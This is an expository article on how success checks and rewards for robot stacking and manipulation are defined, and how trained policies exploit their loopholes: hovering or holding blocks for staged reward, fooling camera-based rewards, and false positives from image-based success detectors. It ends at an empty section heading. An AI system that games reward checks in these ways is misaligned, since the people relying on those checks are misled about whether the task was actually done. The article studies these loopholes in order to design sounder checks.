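A brick can pass every test of position and orientation while the robot is still holding it. For stacking in simulation, Riedmiller and colleagues therefore based the reward on contact alone. The arm earned 1 when the upper block touched the other block but neither the robot nor the ground, and 0 otherwise. (The printed formula gives the opposite result for a correct stack, probably by mistake.) This reward gives 0 for a block that hovers, is held by the arm, or leans against the other block with one edge on the table.

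A stacking condition that doesn't require the bottom block to be on the table could accept two blocks in mid-air, if the arm picked up the lower one with the other balanced on top. RoboEval, a current benchmark for two-armed robots, rules this out. According to its documentation, *Manipulation Tasks*, the bottom block must touch the table, the top block must touch the bottom block and not the table, and neither gripper may be holding either block.

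Real robots often have no way to sense contact between two objects. Lee, Devin and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Pick-and-Place*, trained robots to stack objects of many shapes and remarked that a stack is "surprisingly difficult to define" for automatic scoring. On the real robots, a stack counted if the top object's centre was more than 2.5 cm above the bottom object's centre and less than 3 cm from it horizontally, with the gripper open. In simulation they could test contact directly, so they dropped the gripper test and widened the horizontal limit to 5 cm.

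They also counted only stacks that existed at the end of the 20-second episode, to exclude cases where one object lands briefly on the other and falls off. A stack that is falling when the episode ends can still be counted.

Stacks of three show why testing each pair of blocks isn't enough. Suppose each cube of width $w$ sits a distance $\delta$ further to the right than the one below. The top cube stays on the middle one if $\delta < w/2$. But the upper two together have their centre of mass at

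$$\frac{\delta + 2\delta}{2} = 1.5\,\delta$$

from the centre of the bottom cube, so they stay up only if $\delta < w/3$. With 4 cm cubes, an offset of 1.5 cm looks safe for each pair, and the stack falls over. Song and colleagues found this kind of overhang in their audit. A designer could add the centre-of-mass calculation to the check, but it's simpler to wait and see whether the stack falls.

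### The StackCube condition

ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.stack_cube* combines several of these tests. The robot has to stack a red cube on a green one, both 4 cm on a side, and succeeds when four conditions hold at the same time:

- The horizontal distance between the cubes' centres is at most $\sqrt{2^2 + 2^2} + 0.5 \approx 3.3$ cm.
- The red cube's centre is 4 cm above the green cube's, give or take 5 mm.
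- The red cube is nearly still, moving at no more than 1 cm per second and turning at no more than 0.5 radians (29°) per second.
- The gripper is not grasping the red cube.

There is no orientation test. A plain cube doesn't need one, because at that height it has to be lying roughly flat unless something props it up. There is also no minimum duration.

Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this rule as the ground truth in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, a study of image-based judges in which a simulated arm made both good and bad placements. The table applies the four tests to some of those placements and to an added hover with a smaller gap.

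| Red cube | Distance | Height | Still | Not grasped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held 1 cm above the green cube | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Held 3 mm above the green cube | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Released 1.8 cm off centre | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| On the table, 4.7 cm behind the green cube | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Only the grasp test rejects the low hover. The cube on the table fails both because its centre is level with the green cube's and because the two centres are too far apart.

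The distance test accepts many overhangs that can't stay up. A cube tips when its centre passes the edge of the cube below, which is 2 cm from the lower cube's centre, measured straight towards a side. Guan and colleagues found that cubes released up to 1.8 cm off centre stayed put and that those released 2.1 cm or more off centre toppled. The code allows 3.3 cm, although its description says "within half of the cube size", which would be 2 cm. The rule relies on gravity to remove the unstable overhangs once the gripper lets go.

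If a cube pivots on the edge without sliding, and its centre starts 0.5 mm beyond the edge, it takes about 58 milliseconds to exceed the speed limits. A program that checks every 50 milliseconds would check at least once before then, while the cube is in place, released and nearly still, and would record a success.

Two other loopholes remain. The grasp test covers only the red cube, so an arm that holds the green cube in the air with the red one on top satisfies all four conditions. An arm might also press down on an overhanging red cube with closed fingers to stop it from tipping, which probably wouldn't register as a grasp. Neither is easy for a robot to find by chance. Ruling out contact with the robot, as Riedmiller and colleagues did, would prevent the pressing.

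### Repairing a faulty check

Song and colleagues used the defects they had found to write repaired checks, with a procedure that other designers can copy:

1. Measure the physical state. A gripper holds an object if its parts exert force on the object, and has released it if they don't, whatever the last command was.
2. Match the conditions to the instruction. Add any that are missing and delete any that the instruction doesn't mention. Leave the thresholds alone unless a threshold is the defect.
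3. Count a success only after the conditions have held for one second. This catches, for example, a phone that tips over just after the robot places it on its stand.
4. Run the repaired check on attempts by the scripted expert and on the states that revealed the defects.

The repaired checks accepted all 1,233 expert episodes in this final test, so the repairs had not made the standard way of doing each task fail. The test doesn't show how the repaired checks treat unusual but valid solutions, which the original tests had also missed. The 61 collected defect states provide some evidence, because 21 of them are correct results that the old checks rejected, but they cover only mistakes already found.

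Song and colleagues also used the repaired checks only to score finished policies. Using the checks as a training reward would test them for new loopholes much more persistently, because the policies they scored had never been rewarded for passing them.

### What strictness costs

An extra condition can only shrink the accepted set. If $A$ is the accepted set, $I$ is the intended set and $C$ contains the states that satisfy the new condition, then

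$$(A \cap C) \setminus I \subseteq A \setminus I \qquad \text{and} \qquad I \setminus (A \cap C) \supseteq I \setminus A$$

The new rule never accepts a wrong state that the old one rejected, but it may reject valid states that the old one accepted. If seven conditions each independently reject 3% of valid stacks, together they reject 19%.

Riedmiller and colleagues define one object as above another when its lowest point is at least as high as the other's highest point. This works for smooth toy blocks but would reject every correct Duplo stack, because the lower brick's studs extend up inside the upper brick, above its lowest point.

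One of the five test combinations in Lee and colleagues' benchmark is a pair of rectangular blocks. They rate it as easy and say the main challenge is aligning the centres closely enough for the stack to count. The rule for real robots counts a stable stack as a failure if its centres are 4 cm apart. Whether that's a mistake depends on whether "stacked" was meant to mean centred.

Stricter conditions also make a sparse reward even harder to find by chance. Under the contact-based reward, DDPG, a standard learning algorithm, made no progress. Riedmiller and colleagues' method learned the task reliably, but it also trained on 13 auxiliary tasks, such as touching and moving the blocks, and needed roughly 5,000 episodes on each of 36 simulated arms.

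A duration condition makes the reward depend on how long the stack has been standing, which isn't visible in a single snapshot of the scene. A learning algorithm that receives only the current positions can't predict when the reward will come, so the designer may have to add a timer to the robot's observations.

Guan and colleagues measured how excessive strictness can affect learning. In each round, their robot made 100 attempts, a vision-language model scored a picture of each result, and the researchers trained the robot's controller to imitate the attempts that the model accepted. In one setting for the stacking task, 91.4% of the robot's final attempts succeeded. When the researchers raised the score needed for acceptance to 0.995, the model accepted only about a third of the good stacks in a test set, and final success fell to 72.8%. When they instead rejected every attempt that the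 model labeled as showing a grasp, final success was 71.0%.

In three other settings, a higher threshold improved final success by 10.6 to 11.4 percentage points. The model scored good results clearly higher than the main kinds of failure in those settings, so the higher threshold removed mostly failures. Where the scores overlapped, it also removed good examples. Adding a second camera view in the setting where the higher threshold had hurt gave 93.8%.

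### Staged rewards and their loopholes

Designers usually make a strict condition learnable by adding rewards for the stages that lead to it. ManiSkill does this for StackCube:

| Stage reached | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Moving towards the red cube | 0 to 2 |
| Grasping it and carrying it to the green cube | 4 to 5 |
| Red cube in position on the green cube | 6 to 7 |
| All four success conditions met | 8 |

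An arm that holds the red cube motionless in position, without letting go, already earns 6.75 per step. It gets 6 for the position, 0.5 for keeping the cube still, and 0.25 because fingers around a 4 cm cube are half open. Suppose that letting go succeeds with probability $p$, and that a fallen cube leaves the arm with at most 2 per step for the rest of the episode. Letting go is then certain to be worthwhile only if

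$$8p + 2(1 - p) > 6.75, \qquad \text{that is, if } p > 0.79$$

when the fallen cube earns the full 2. If the training code ends the episode at the first success, the arm collects the 8 only once, and two steps of holding are worth more.

Lee and colleagues added a final stage that rewards the gripper for moving to about 10 cm above the stacked object. Holding the object in place earns 0.8 per step, and leaving it there earns up to 1. The arm receives the reward for the most advanced stage it has reached. They also made the stages overlap, so the reward for hovering over the lower object starts before the arm loses any reward for lifting. This removes the gap in reward that had kept an earlier arm from lowering its brick.

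Rewards for the later stages of a task can also have unintended effects. *Into My Arms* (2026) trained a robot with a torso, arms and head to move objects to a goal. When the robot earned a reward for precise placement at every step, it rushed to the goal to collect the reward for longer, and placed the object less precisely. The researchers instead rewarded the change in precision from one step to the next, which adds up to the net improvement however quickly the robot arrives. They also rewarded the robot for returning to its default posture afterwards, but only while the object was at the goal, because otherwise the robot could earn the reward by pushing the object aside on the way back.

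Rewarding changes in progress works less cleanly when later rewards count for less. If $\Phi_t$ is the progress at step $t$ and the discount factor is $\gamma$, then over a long episode

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\,(\Phi_{t+1} - \Phi_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\,\Phi_{t+1} - \Phi_0$$

The right-hand side is a scaled-down reward for high progress at every step, so it brings back a weaker incentive to hurry. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), which estimates progress with a trained model, warns that this kind of reward can make a robot stay in a safe, nearly finished state, because trying to finish risks losing the progress it has made. To prevent this, it uses potential-based shaping and a separate reward for completing the task.

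A bonus for completing each stage also discourages stalling. *FlowDPG* (2026) tested this on a long task in which a robot opens a small case, handles a pod, closes the case and puts it in place. Without the stage bonuses, the reward didn't strongly favour finishing a stage over hovering near its end, and 76% of attempts completed all the stages. With only a bonus at the end of the task, 60% did, fewer than before reinforcement learning. The robot often skipped the pod and put the unopened case straight in its place, since an unopened case looks much the same as one that has been opened and closed again.

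## What a verified pose guarantees

Stricter conditions need more measurements, such as an object's tilt or the height of its lowest point. On a real robot, these are estimates, usually from camera images. A policy can therefore also earn reward without doing the task by learning to reach states where the estimate is wrong.

Let $I$ and $A$ be the intended and accepted sets as before, with $A$ based on exact measurements, and let $\hat A$ be the states that earn the reward with estimated poses. Then

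$$\hat A \setminus I \;\subseteq\; (A \setminus I) \,\cup\, (\hat A \setminus A)$$

Every wrongly rewarded state therefore involves a wrong condition ($A \setminus I$) or a wrong measurement ($\hat A \setminus A$). Verifying the pose reduces only measurement errors. Popov and colleagues' flipped brick was an error in the condition, because its bottom face really was above the threshold. A real brick in that position would pass every pose check, and the robot would still be rewarded for flipping it.

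### Where estimates go wrong

The robot's gripper is a common cause of error because it blocks the camera's view of the object it is handling. In *Object-Centric Residual RL for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real VLA Enhancement*, Kim, Saito and colleagues (2026) gave a real arm's controller estimated object poses and discarded any estimate with a low confidence score. Some bad estimates still got through. The tracker lost a cube hidden by the gripper in one case, drifted away from the true pose in another, and followed a reflection in a third. The controller succeeded in 76 of 100 trials when its training had included noisy and missing poses, and in 52 when it had not. These poses guided the robot's movements and did not determine its reward, but the same errors could make a reward wrong.

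Distance is the hardest part of the pose to estimate with a single camera, as Shaikewitz, Georgiou and Carlone (2025) also found in *Uncertainty Quantification for Visual Object Pose Estimation*. Suppose a camera 80 cm above the table has a focal length of 600 pixels. A 5 cm cube is then 37.5 pixels wide in the image. A one-pixel error in that width changes the estimated distance by $80/37.5 \approx 2.1$ cm, while a one-pixel error in the cube's sideways position shifts the estimated position by only 1.3 mm. If the camera looks straight down, the distance error is an error in the cube's estimated height.

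A real robot has exploited this kind of ambiguity. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks* (2019), Schoettler, Nair and colleagues rewarded an arm for making one camera's image match a picture of a plug in its socket. The arm learned to move the plug down in front of the socket or behind it, which looked much the same from that angle.

Symmetry causes errors when the feature that would reveal an object's orientation is hidden. In *SE(3)-PoseFlow* (2025), a robot that relied on a single estimate of a mug's pose grasped the mug in nine of ten attempts when the handle was visible and six of ten when it was hidden. When the robot considered several possible poses, it succeeded in nine of ten attempts with the handle hidden.

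Lighting and motion also affect how accurately a pose is measured. *Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Safe Control with Force Sensing* (2025) used printed markers to locate an object, and changes in lighting sometimes caused errors of more than 2 cm that looked like real movement. A 5 cm cube resting on the table has its centre at 2.5 cm, so an upward error of 2 cm would put the measured centre at 4.5 cm, above even the 4.33 cm threshold that no cube on the table can reach.

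A policy gains little from a random error, because it can't make the error happen again. But it can learn to repeat an error that depends on its own behaviour, such as one that occurs whenever the gripper is in front of the cube.

### A margin for error

If a designer knows the largest possible error, a margin can rule out false acceptances. Let $h$ be the true height, $\hat h$ the measured height and $e$ the largest error. The program should accept only if

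$$\hat h > \theta + e, \qquad \text{which implies} \qquad h \ge \hat h - e > \theta$$

With a threshold of $\theta = 3$ cm and a maximum error of $e = 8$ mm, the measured height has to exceed 3.8 cm to guarantee that the true height exceeds 3 cm. This stricter test rejects some real successes. An object at a true height of 4 cm could have a measured height of 3.2 cm and fail, and only objects above $\theta + 2e = 4.6$ cm are certain to pass.

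The margin guarantees only that the reference point is above 3 cm, which isn't enough to show that a 5 cm cube has left the table. To guarantee that the point is above the safe threshold of 4.33 cm, the measured height must exceed 5.13 cm.

Orientation errors also matter if the condition uses the object's lowest point. An orientation error of $\delta$ radians moves a point at distance $r$ from the reference point by at most $r\delta$. A 10° error moves the corners of the same cube by at most 7.6 mm.

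Some conditions are too precise to verify. ManiSkill's stacking rule requires one cube's centre to be 4 cm above the other's, within 5 mm. If the measured height difference can be off by 8 mm, even a measurement of exactly 4 cm can't prove that the cubes meet this condition.

### Comparing the image with a rendering

One way to check a pose is to render the object in that pose and compare the rendering with the camera image. *FoundationPose* (2023), the estimator that Kim and colleagues used, works this way. According to *RGBTrack* (2025), it starts with several guesses, adjusts each one with a neural network that compares a rendering with the image, and ranks the results with another network. This takes over a second, so during tracking the program adjusts only its latest estimate, about 32 times per second. *HARBOR* (2026) adds a running confidence score that depends on how much the rendered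 and observed images differ in colour and depth.

Pose verification is weakest where pose estimates are already most likely to be wrong. *Prior Availability in Industrial Visual Sim-to-Real* (2026), a review, lists occlusion, plain surfaces, symmetry, clutter and transparent or reflective materials as problems.

Another option is to train a network to recognise bad estimates. The detector in *Tracing Back Error Sources to Explain and Mitigate Pose Estimation Failures* (2026) was 92% accurate in simulation. On 108 real grasping tasks, a version retrained on real grasps was 80.5% accurate at predicting whether the grasp would succeed.

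### Certificates

*A Certifiable Algorithm for Simultaneous Shape Estimation and Object Tracking* (2024) defines a *certifiable algorithm* as one that returns a solution with either a proof that it is the best one or a limit on how far it is from the best. For poses, the best solution is usually the one that most closely fits the *keypoints*, which are chosen points on the object that a neural network finds in the sensor data. If the network misplaces the keypoints, the resulting pose is wrong too, even though the proof that it is the best fit is still valid.

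*Certifiable Object Pose Estimation* (Talak, Peng and Carlone, 2022) tries to certify the estimated pose. Let $S$ be the set of all poses that could have produced the observed depth data. The true pose is in $S$, since it produced the data. The program checks whether the estimate is also in $S$, and whether all the poses in $S$ are within a small distance $\delta$ of one another. If both hold, the estimate is within $\delta$ of the true pose. A mug with its handle out of sight fails the second check, because many poses fit the data.

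| Object | Correct, all estimates | Correct, estimates that fit the data | Estimates that pass both checks | Correct, estimates that pass both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | 78% | 78% | 32% | 100% |
| Mug | 68% | 83% | 22% | 100% |
| Cracker box | 68% | 69% | 42% | 100% |

The depth data for the cap and mug was simulated, and the data for the cracker box came from a real camera. For these three objects, a pose's fit to the data was weak evidence that it was correct, and most estimates received no certificate. A reward program that required a certificate would reject most real successes.

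The certificate also depends on what counts as a small distance. Talak and colleagues measure the distance between the object's surfaces in the two poses, so their certificate, like the ADI measure, can't confirm which face of a cube is on top.

### Sets that contain the true pose

*Conformal prediction* turns a single estimate into a set of possible answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability. Yang and Pavone (2023), in *Object Pose Estimation with Statistical Guarantees*, applied it to poses. A network marks the most likely pixel $q_k$ for each keypoint and gives it a probability $p_k$. On calibration images, where the true positions $y_k$ are available, they compute a score for each image:

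$$s = \max_k \; p_k \,\lVert y_k - q_k \rVert$$

The score is high when the network is confident and wrong about at least one keypoint. For a 90% guarantee with 200 calibration images, the cutoff $\tau$ is the 181st smallest score. In a new image, each keypoint gets a disk of radius $\tau/p_k$ around its marked pixel, and the pose set contains every pose that puts all the keypoints inside their disks.

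The guarantee holds if the new image comes from the same source as the 200 calibration images. Its score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 201, so it has at least a 181/201 chance, or just over 90%, of being no higher than the cutoff. In the experiments, the sets contained the true pose about 90% of the time, as intended.

A reward program that uses such a set should accept only if every pose in the set satisfies the condition. Some of Yang and Pavone's sets were so large that the rotation could be wrong by 180°, and a set that large can't rule out an upside-down brick.

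The score covers all the keypoints at once because it takes the maximum over them. Shaikewitz and colleagues instead calibrated each keypoint separately. On one set of images, their regions contained 91% of the individual keypoints, but the resulting pose sets contained the true pose only 69% of the time. If each of ten regions had a 90% chance of containing its keypoint and the errors were independent, all ten would contain their keypoints $0.9^{10} = 35\%$ of the time.

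### Another camera, touch and force

A second camera helps most if it views the scene from a different direction. A camera at the side of the table measures height from an object's position in the image instead of its apparent size, so a one-pixel error changes the measured height by about a millimetre instead of two centimetres. More cameras also make it less likely that the robot blocks every view. *Bi-Manual Manipulation and Attachment via Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used three cameras and put eight markers on each block.

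Touch sensors can show when an object's apparent movement is false. In *Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Safe Control with Force Sensing*, the program assumed that the object had not moved if the touch sensors read zero. Touch can also supply some of the information lost when the hand blocks the view. In *Neural feels with neural fields* (2023), adding touch to vision reduced the average pose error by 22% in simulation but only 3.9% on real data, and it helped most when the hand hid most of the object. *V-HOP* (2025) reports a 32% lower error than that method on a test with heavy occlusion.

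The gripper's motor provides evidence that doesn't depend on a camera. In *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025), the program registers a grasp if the gripper is commanded to close and something stops it from closing fully. The robot succeeds if it has a grasp and its gripper is more than 7 cm above its base. Both measurements are probably very reliable, but the condition doesn't check which object is in the gripper.

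### States that a policy has sought out

A 95% guarantee holds on average over states like those in the calibration data. Suppose the gripper hides the cube in 5% of the calibration images, and the estimator is wrong whenever the cube is hidden and right otherwise. The guarantee is then correct. But if the robot earns reward from the error and learns to hide the cube every time, the estimator will always be wrong.

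Suppose a policy visits no state more than $w$ times as often as it appears in the calibration data. If the error rate on the calibration data is $\alpha$, the error rate under the policy is at most $w\alpha$. With $\alpha = 5\%$, this limit reaches 100% at $w = 20$, and a trained policy can easily reach that ratio for some states.

An estimator's overall accuracy doesn't guarantee the same accuracy among the rewarded states, even before training changes the policy. Suppose an untrained robot lifts the cube twice in 1,000 attempts, and the estimator wrongly reports a lift in 1% of the others. The robot then receives about 12 rewards, 10 of them false, although the estimator is right 99% of the time.

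A change of lighting can break a guarantee even when no policy is searching for errors. In *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026) used computer-generated images of a spacecraft to calibrate sets of poses meant to contain the true pose 90% of the time, then tested them on photographs of a model. The sets contained the true pose in 80.4% of the photographs taken in soft light and 66.0% of those taken under a harsh lamp. Some failures produced an empty set, which is a warning. But in 8.0% of the soft-light photographs and 18.1% of the harsh-lamp ones, the set looked normal and excluded the true pose. Altering the calibration images to look like the photographs raised coverage to about 93% and cut these silent failures to about 3%.

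That remedy works because the lighting stays the same after calibration. A policy in training keeps changing which states it visits in response to the rewards. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) introduced the term *feedback covariate shift* for cases in which the data collected so far determine which data are collected next. In principle, a designer can correct for this shift by giving more weight to calibration examples that the new policy is more likely to encounter. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) takes this approach, but notes that the weights are hard to compute for high-dimensional data, which has limited practical use. Wan and colleagues conclude that conformal failure detection holds for a fixed policy but weakens for one trained against the detector.

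### Tracked poses as rewards on real robots

Several projects have rewarded real robots for tracked positions. *Bridging the Human to Robot Dexterity Gap through Object-Oriented Rewards* (2024) tracked points on an object and rewarded a robot hand for moving them as a person had in a video. The hand learned to open a music box in under an hour of practice. *RealAnt* (2020) rewarded a walking robot for its forward speed, calculated from the position of a printed tag. Learning was harder because fast movement blurred the tag and small errors in position became large errors in speed.

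The closest thing to an exploited pose estimate comes from Shahriar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. A camera on a real arm filmed the scene, and a detector marked the pixels that belonged to the target. The reward grew with the share $R'$ of the image that these pixels covered:

$$R = \frac{2}{1 + e^{-10R'}} - 1$$

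The arm's reward depends on how much of the image the detector marks as the target, because an object takes up more of the image as the camera approaches. But if the detector wrongly marks 30% of the image as the target, the arm receives 0.9 out of a possible 1, wherever the target is. During training, the arm tried to collect reward from such false detections.

No published study appears to have rewarded a real robot only for poses that passed a certificate or a conformal test, and then checked whether the robot learned to exploit the remaining errors. Such a study would need an independent record of the true poses, for instance from motion capture, to compare with the rewards throughout training.

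Many projects train in simulation, where poses are exact, so the robot can't learn to exploit errors in pose estimation. *Crossing the Human-Robot Embodiment Gap with Sim-to-Real RL using One Human Demonstration* (2025) rewarded a simulated robot for moving an object through a series of poses, then ran the finished policy on a real robot. Pose estimation errors can still make such a robot fail.

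## Success detectors trained on images

A reward based on estimated poses needs a program that locates the object and a rule about where the object has to be. A success detector replaces both with a neural network trained to distinguish images that people have labelled as successful or failed attempts. Nobody has to choose a reference point, a choice that Popov and colleagues got wrong with their brick. But the outcomes the detector accepts depend on which images people labelled and how the network generalises from them, so nobody can identify those outcomes by reading the code.

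### From labelled images to a reward

Let $x_n$ be a labelled image, with $y_n = 1$ if it shows a success and $y_n = 0$ if it shows a failure. The network turns each image into a probability of success $p(x)$, and training adjusts the network to reduce

$$-\sum_n \bigl[\, y_n \log p(x_n) + (1 - y_n) \log\bigl(1 - p(x_n)\bigr) \bigr]$$

A success image assigned a probability of 0.9 adds 0.1 to this sum, and one assigned 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes count the most.

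During reinforcement learning, a threshold, such as the 0.85 used in *PAKT*, can turn this probability into a sparse reward. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) instead uses $\log p(x)$ as the reward. If the probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01 and then to 0.1 as the robot approaches the goal, the logarithm rises by 2.3 each time, although a threshold of 0.5 would reject all three images. The logarithm can therefore guide the robot as a shaping reward does.

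A detector can also judge things that are hard to express as positions. In one of Singh and colleagues' tasks, a robot arm had to drape a cloth over a box. When they rewarded the arm for bringing its hand close to a goal position, it moved there in a straight line and left the cloth undraped. The arm did drape the cloth when they computed the reward from images of it.

### Why training finds the false positives

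The labelled images cover only a small part of what the robot's camera could see. On unfamiliar images, the network may accept a failure or reject a success. As with hand-written checks, accepting a failure (a false positive) usually does more damage, because the robot learns to repeat whatever earned the reward.

An ordinary accuracy test can easily miss false positives. Suppose that a detector mistakes one in 10,000 of the failure images a robot might produce for a success and, for simplicity, that the images are independent. A test on 1,000 failure images then has a 90% chance of finding no false positives. A robot that practises for 25,000 steps, as in the draping task, has a 92% chance of reaching at least one.

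Singh and colleagues note that only a set of failure images covering the whole state space would prevent this. Nobody can collect such a set in advance, so in the early remedies researchers collected failures during training.

### The robot's own attempts as examples of failure

*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced VICE, a method that requires only examples of success from the user. VICE treats every state the robot reaches as an example of failure. It retrains the classifier on both sets of examples, updates the policy, and repeats. If the robot exploits a false positive, that state keeps appearing among the failures until the classifier rejects it.

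The robot's real successes also go into the failure set, but this does less harm than one might expect. With equally large sets, the best possible classifier gives a state $s$ the score

$$D(s) = \frac{p_{+}(s)}{p_{+}(s) + p_{\pi}(s)}$$

where $p_{+}(s)$ is how common the state is among the user's examples and $p_{\pi}(s)$ is how common it is among the robot's attempts. A real success that is equally common in both sets scores 0.5. A false positive that never occurs in the user's examples scores 0. (The formula in VICE also takes into account how likely the policy was to choose its action.)

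Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a fixed classifier whose failure examples came from a robot moving at random, and with a sparse reward based on the true success condition. The table gives the average final distance to the goal in five simulated trials, so lower is better.

| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | True sparse reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a point through a maze | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
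| Crawling to a goal on four legs | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pushing a cylinder with an arm | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The crawling robot started 3 m from its goal, so it made almost no progress with the fixed classifier. The distances don't show whether it had found false positives or received too little guidance. Guidance clearly mattered, because VICE outperformed even the true reward on two tasks. Fu and colleagues attribute this to a shaping effect, since the learned probabilities give credit for partial progress, unlike the true reward.

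VICE needed between 500 and 10,000 success examples per task, and its learning algorithm required millions of steps. Singh and colleagues made it practical for a real arm by switching to a more efficient algorithm and occasionally asking a person to label an image. At fixed intervals, the program chose, from the images collected since the last question, the one the classifier rated most likely to show success. False positives have high scores, so labeling the highest-scoring images is most likely to expose them. Asking about the images on which the classifier was least certain worked less well in their tests.

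Each task used 80 success images and the answers to 25 to 75 questions, fewer than one question for every 200 steps. Training took 90 minutes to four hours. The table gives success rates over ten trials.

| Task | Fixed classifier | Human labels only | VICE only | VICE with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
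| Put a book on a shelf | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

In the combined method, a "yes" label adds the image to the success examples, while a "no" changes nothing because VICE already counts the image as a failure. The labels therefore help by giving the classifier more varied examples of success, which is not what the rule for selecting images suggests. The failures come from the robot's own attempts.

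Both methods relied on resetting the scene between attempts. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that VICE has further difficulties when the robot practises without resets.

### From one classifier per task to general models

A classifier trained for one task usually has to be retrained when the task or camera changes. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (2023), Du, Konyushkova and colleagues tried to avoid this by starting from Flamingo, a model already trained on large amounts of text and images. They turned success detection into a yes-or-no question about a short video clip, such as whether the robot had inserted a gear. Human annotators marked the moment of success in each recording, and these marks supplied the answers for further training.

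For robot tasks, an episode counted as a success only if the task was incomplete in the first clip and complete in the last. This rule excludes scenes in which the task is already complete before the robot moves, a fault that Chen and colleagues later found in a hand-written benchmark.

The Flamingo detector was more accurate than detectors designed for each setting when the instructions were new, the camera had moved or extra objects were present. Du and colleagues did not necessarily expect it to be more accurate under familiar conditions, for which the specialised detectors had been carefully tuned. It still had difficulty with videos of people doing everyday tasks.

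Single-task classifiers still work well in some real-robot training. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that uses a classifier trained for each task before practice begins. The classifier's yes-or-no output serves as a sparse reward. HIL-SERL learned to assemble a timing belt, a computer motherboard and an IKEA shelf, among other tasks, and reached near-perfect success rates on almost all its tasks after 1 to 2.5 hours of training.

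Other parts of the system probably made it harder for the robot to find false positives. The learning algorithm draws half of its data from 20 to 30 human demonstrations, and a person can take over the arm when it goes wrong. Luo and colleagues included these features to speed up learning, but the demonstrations and corrections also keep the robot close to situations that people have shown it. Singh and colleagues' arm had success images but no demonstrations or corrections, and it failed every trial with a fixed classifier.

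### How accurate current detectors are

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources, with widely varying robots, cameras and tasks. It measured *balanced accuracy*, which averages the share of successes a model accepts and the share of failures it rejects, so guessing gives 0.5.

The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.77. If a detector is right 77% of the time on both successes and failures, and a half-trained robot succeeds in one attempt out of ten, the detector correctly accepts 7.7% of attempts and wrongly accepts 20.7%. Nearly three quarters of the rewards are then for failed attempts.

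Accuracy depended mostly on which visual details showed the outcome. Models did well when success meant that an object had visibly moved. On a set of assembly tasks that depended on precise contact, no model exceeded 0.60. This is a problem for replacing strict geometric conditions with images, because those conditions test contact and release, among other things. Four of the sources had recorded force or sound as well as video, but the detectors did not use the force or sound data.

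All five detectors trained specifically to recognise robot failures scored below the general models they were built from, though two were nearly level. A detector can also have a high published accuracy and still be useless. RoboFAC-7B's published accuracy was 80.6%, but 79.7% of the attempts in that test set were failures, so labelling every attempt a failure would have scored almost as well. On a balanced set of 60 attempts in FailBench, RoboFAC-7B labelled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

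Navasardyan and colleagues also read the reasoning that Gemma-4-31B, one of the best models, produced alongside its wrong answers. It tended to judge doubtful cases as successes. In one case it described some grapes as inside the gripper, although two of three camera views showed them on the table. Its wrong answers came with longer reasoning than its right ones, so more reasoning does not seem to fix the problem. This inspection was informal and covered a small share of the errors.

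Cropping the images helped somewhat. A model first marked the part of the scene that would show whether the task had succeeded, and the detector then saw only that part. This raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 0.773 to 0.797. It corrected 223 wrong verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong, and the score on the assembly tasks rose only from 0.57 to 0.59.

FailBench did not include the strongest commercial models of 2026. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, tested some of them alongside a new detector of that name. RoboJev receives the instruction, ten frames of the attempt and the last frame from any other cameras. Instead of generating a written answer, the program reads the scores $z_1$ and $z_0$ that the model assigns to "true" and "false" and converts them into a probability:

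$$p = \frac{e^{(z_1 + b_1)/T}}{e^{(z_0 + b_0)/T} + e^{(z_1 + b_1)/T}}$$

The constants $b_0$, $b_1$ and $T$ bring the probabilities closer to the actual success rates. $T$ is 0.9, so if the two $b$ terms are equal and "true" scores 2 points higher than "false", the probability is 0.90. This is the probability that the task is complete, and it does not measure partial progress.

| Test | RoboJev | Same model before robot training |
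|---|---|---|
| 268 attempts by a robot type used in training | 95.2% | 88.1% |
| 459 attempts from new laboratories and robots | 78.2% | 79.4% |

These are balanced accuracies. The extra training, on about 52,600 robot episodes, helped with the familiar robot but not with new ones, much as in FailBench. GPT-6 Astra reached 93.3% on the familiar robot with only four frames and no training on that robot. The recordings came from ArmnetBench, one of FailBench's sources, where the best model in FailBench scored 78%. The two studies selected different attempts, so comparing these scores doesn't show how much newer models have improved, but FailBench's 0.77 probably understates the accuracy of the best current models.

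RoboJev's probabilities differed from the actual success rates by an average of 3.2 percentage points on the familiar robot and 14.8 on the new ones. A threshold of 0.9 that lets through few failures in one laboratory may therefore let through many in another.

Some videos do not show the outcome. The human labeller could not clearly classify 65 of the 200 videos that Chen collected from public datasets, and the accuracy figures for those datasets exclude them. Chen also did not use RoboJev to train a robot, so none of these figures measure its accuracy on attempts by a policy trained on its outputs.

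### Choosing the threshold

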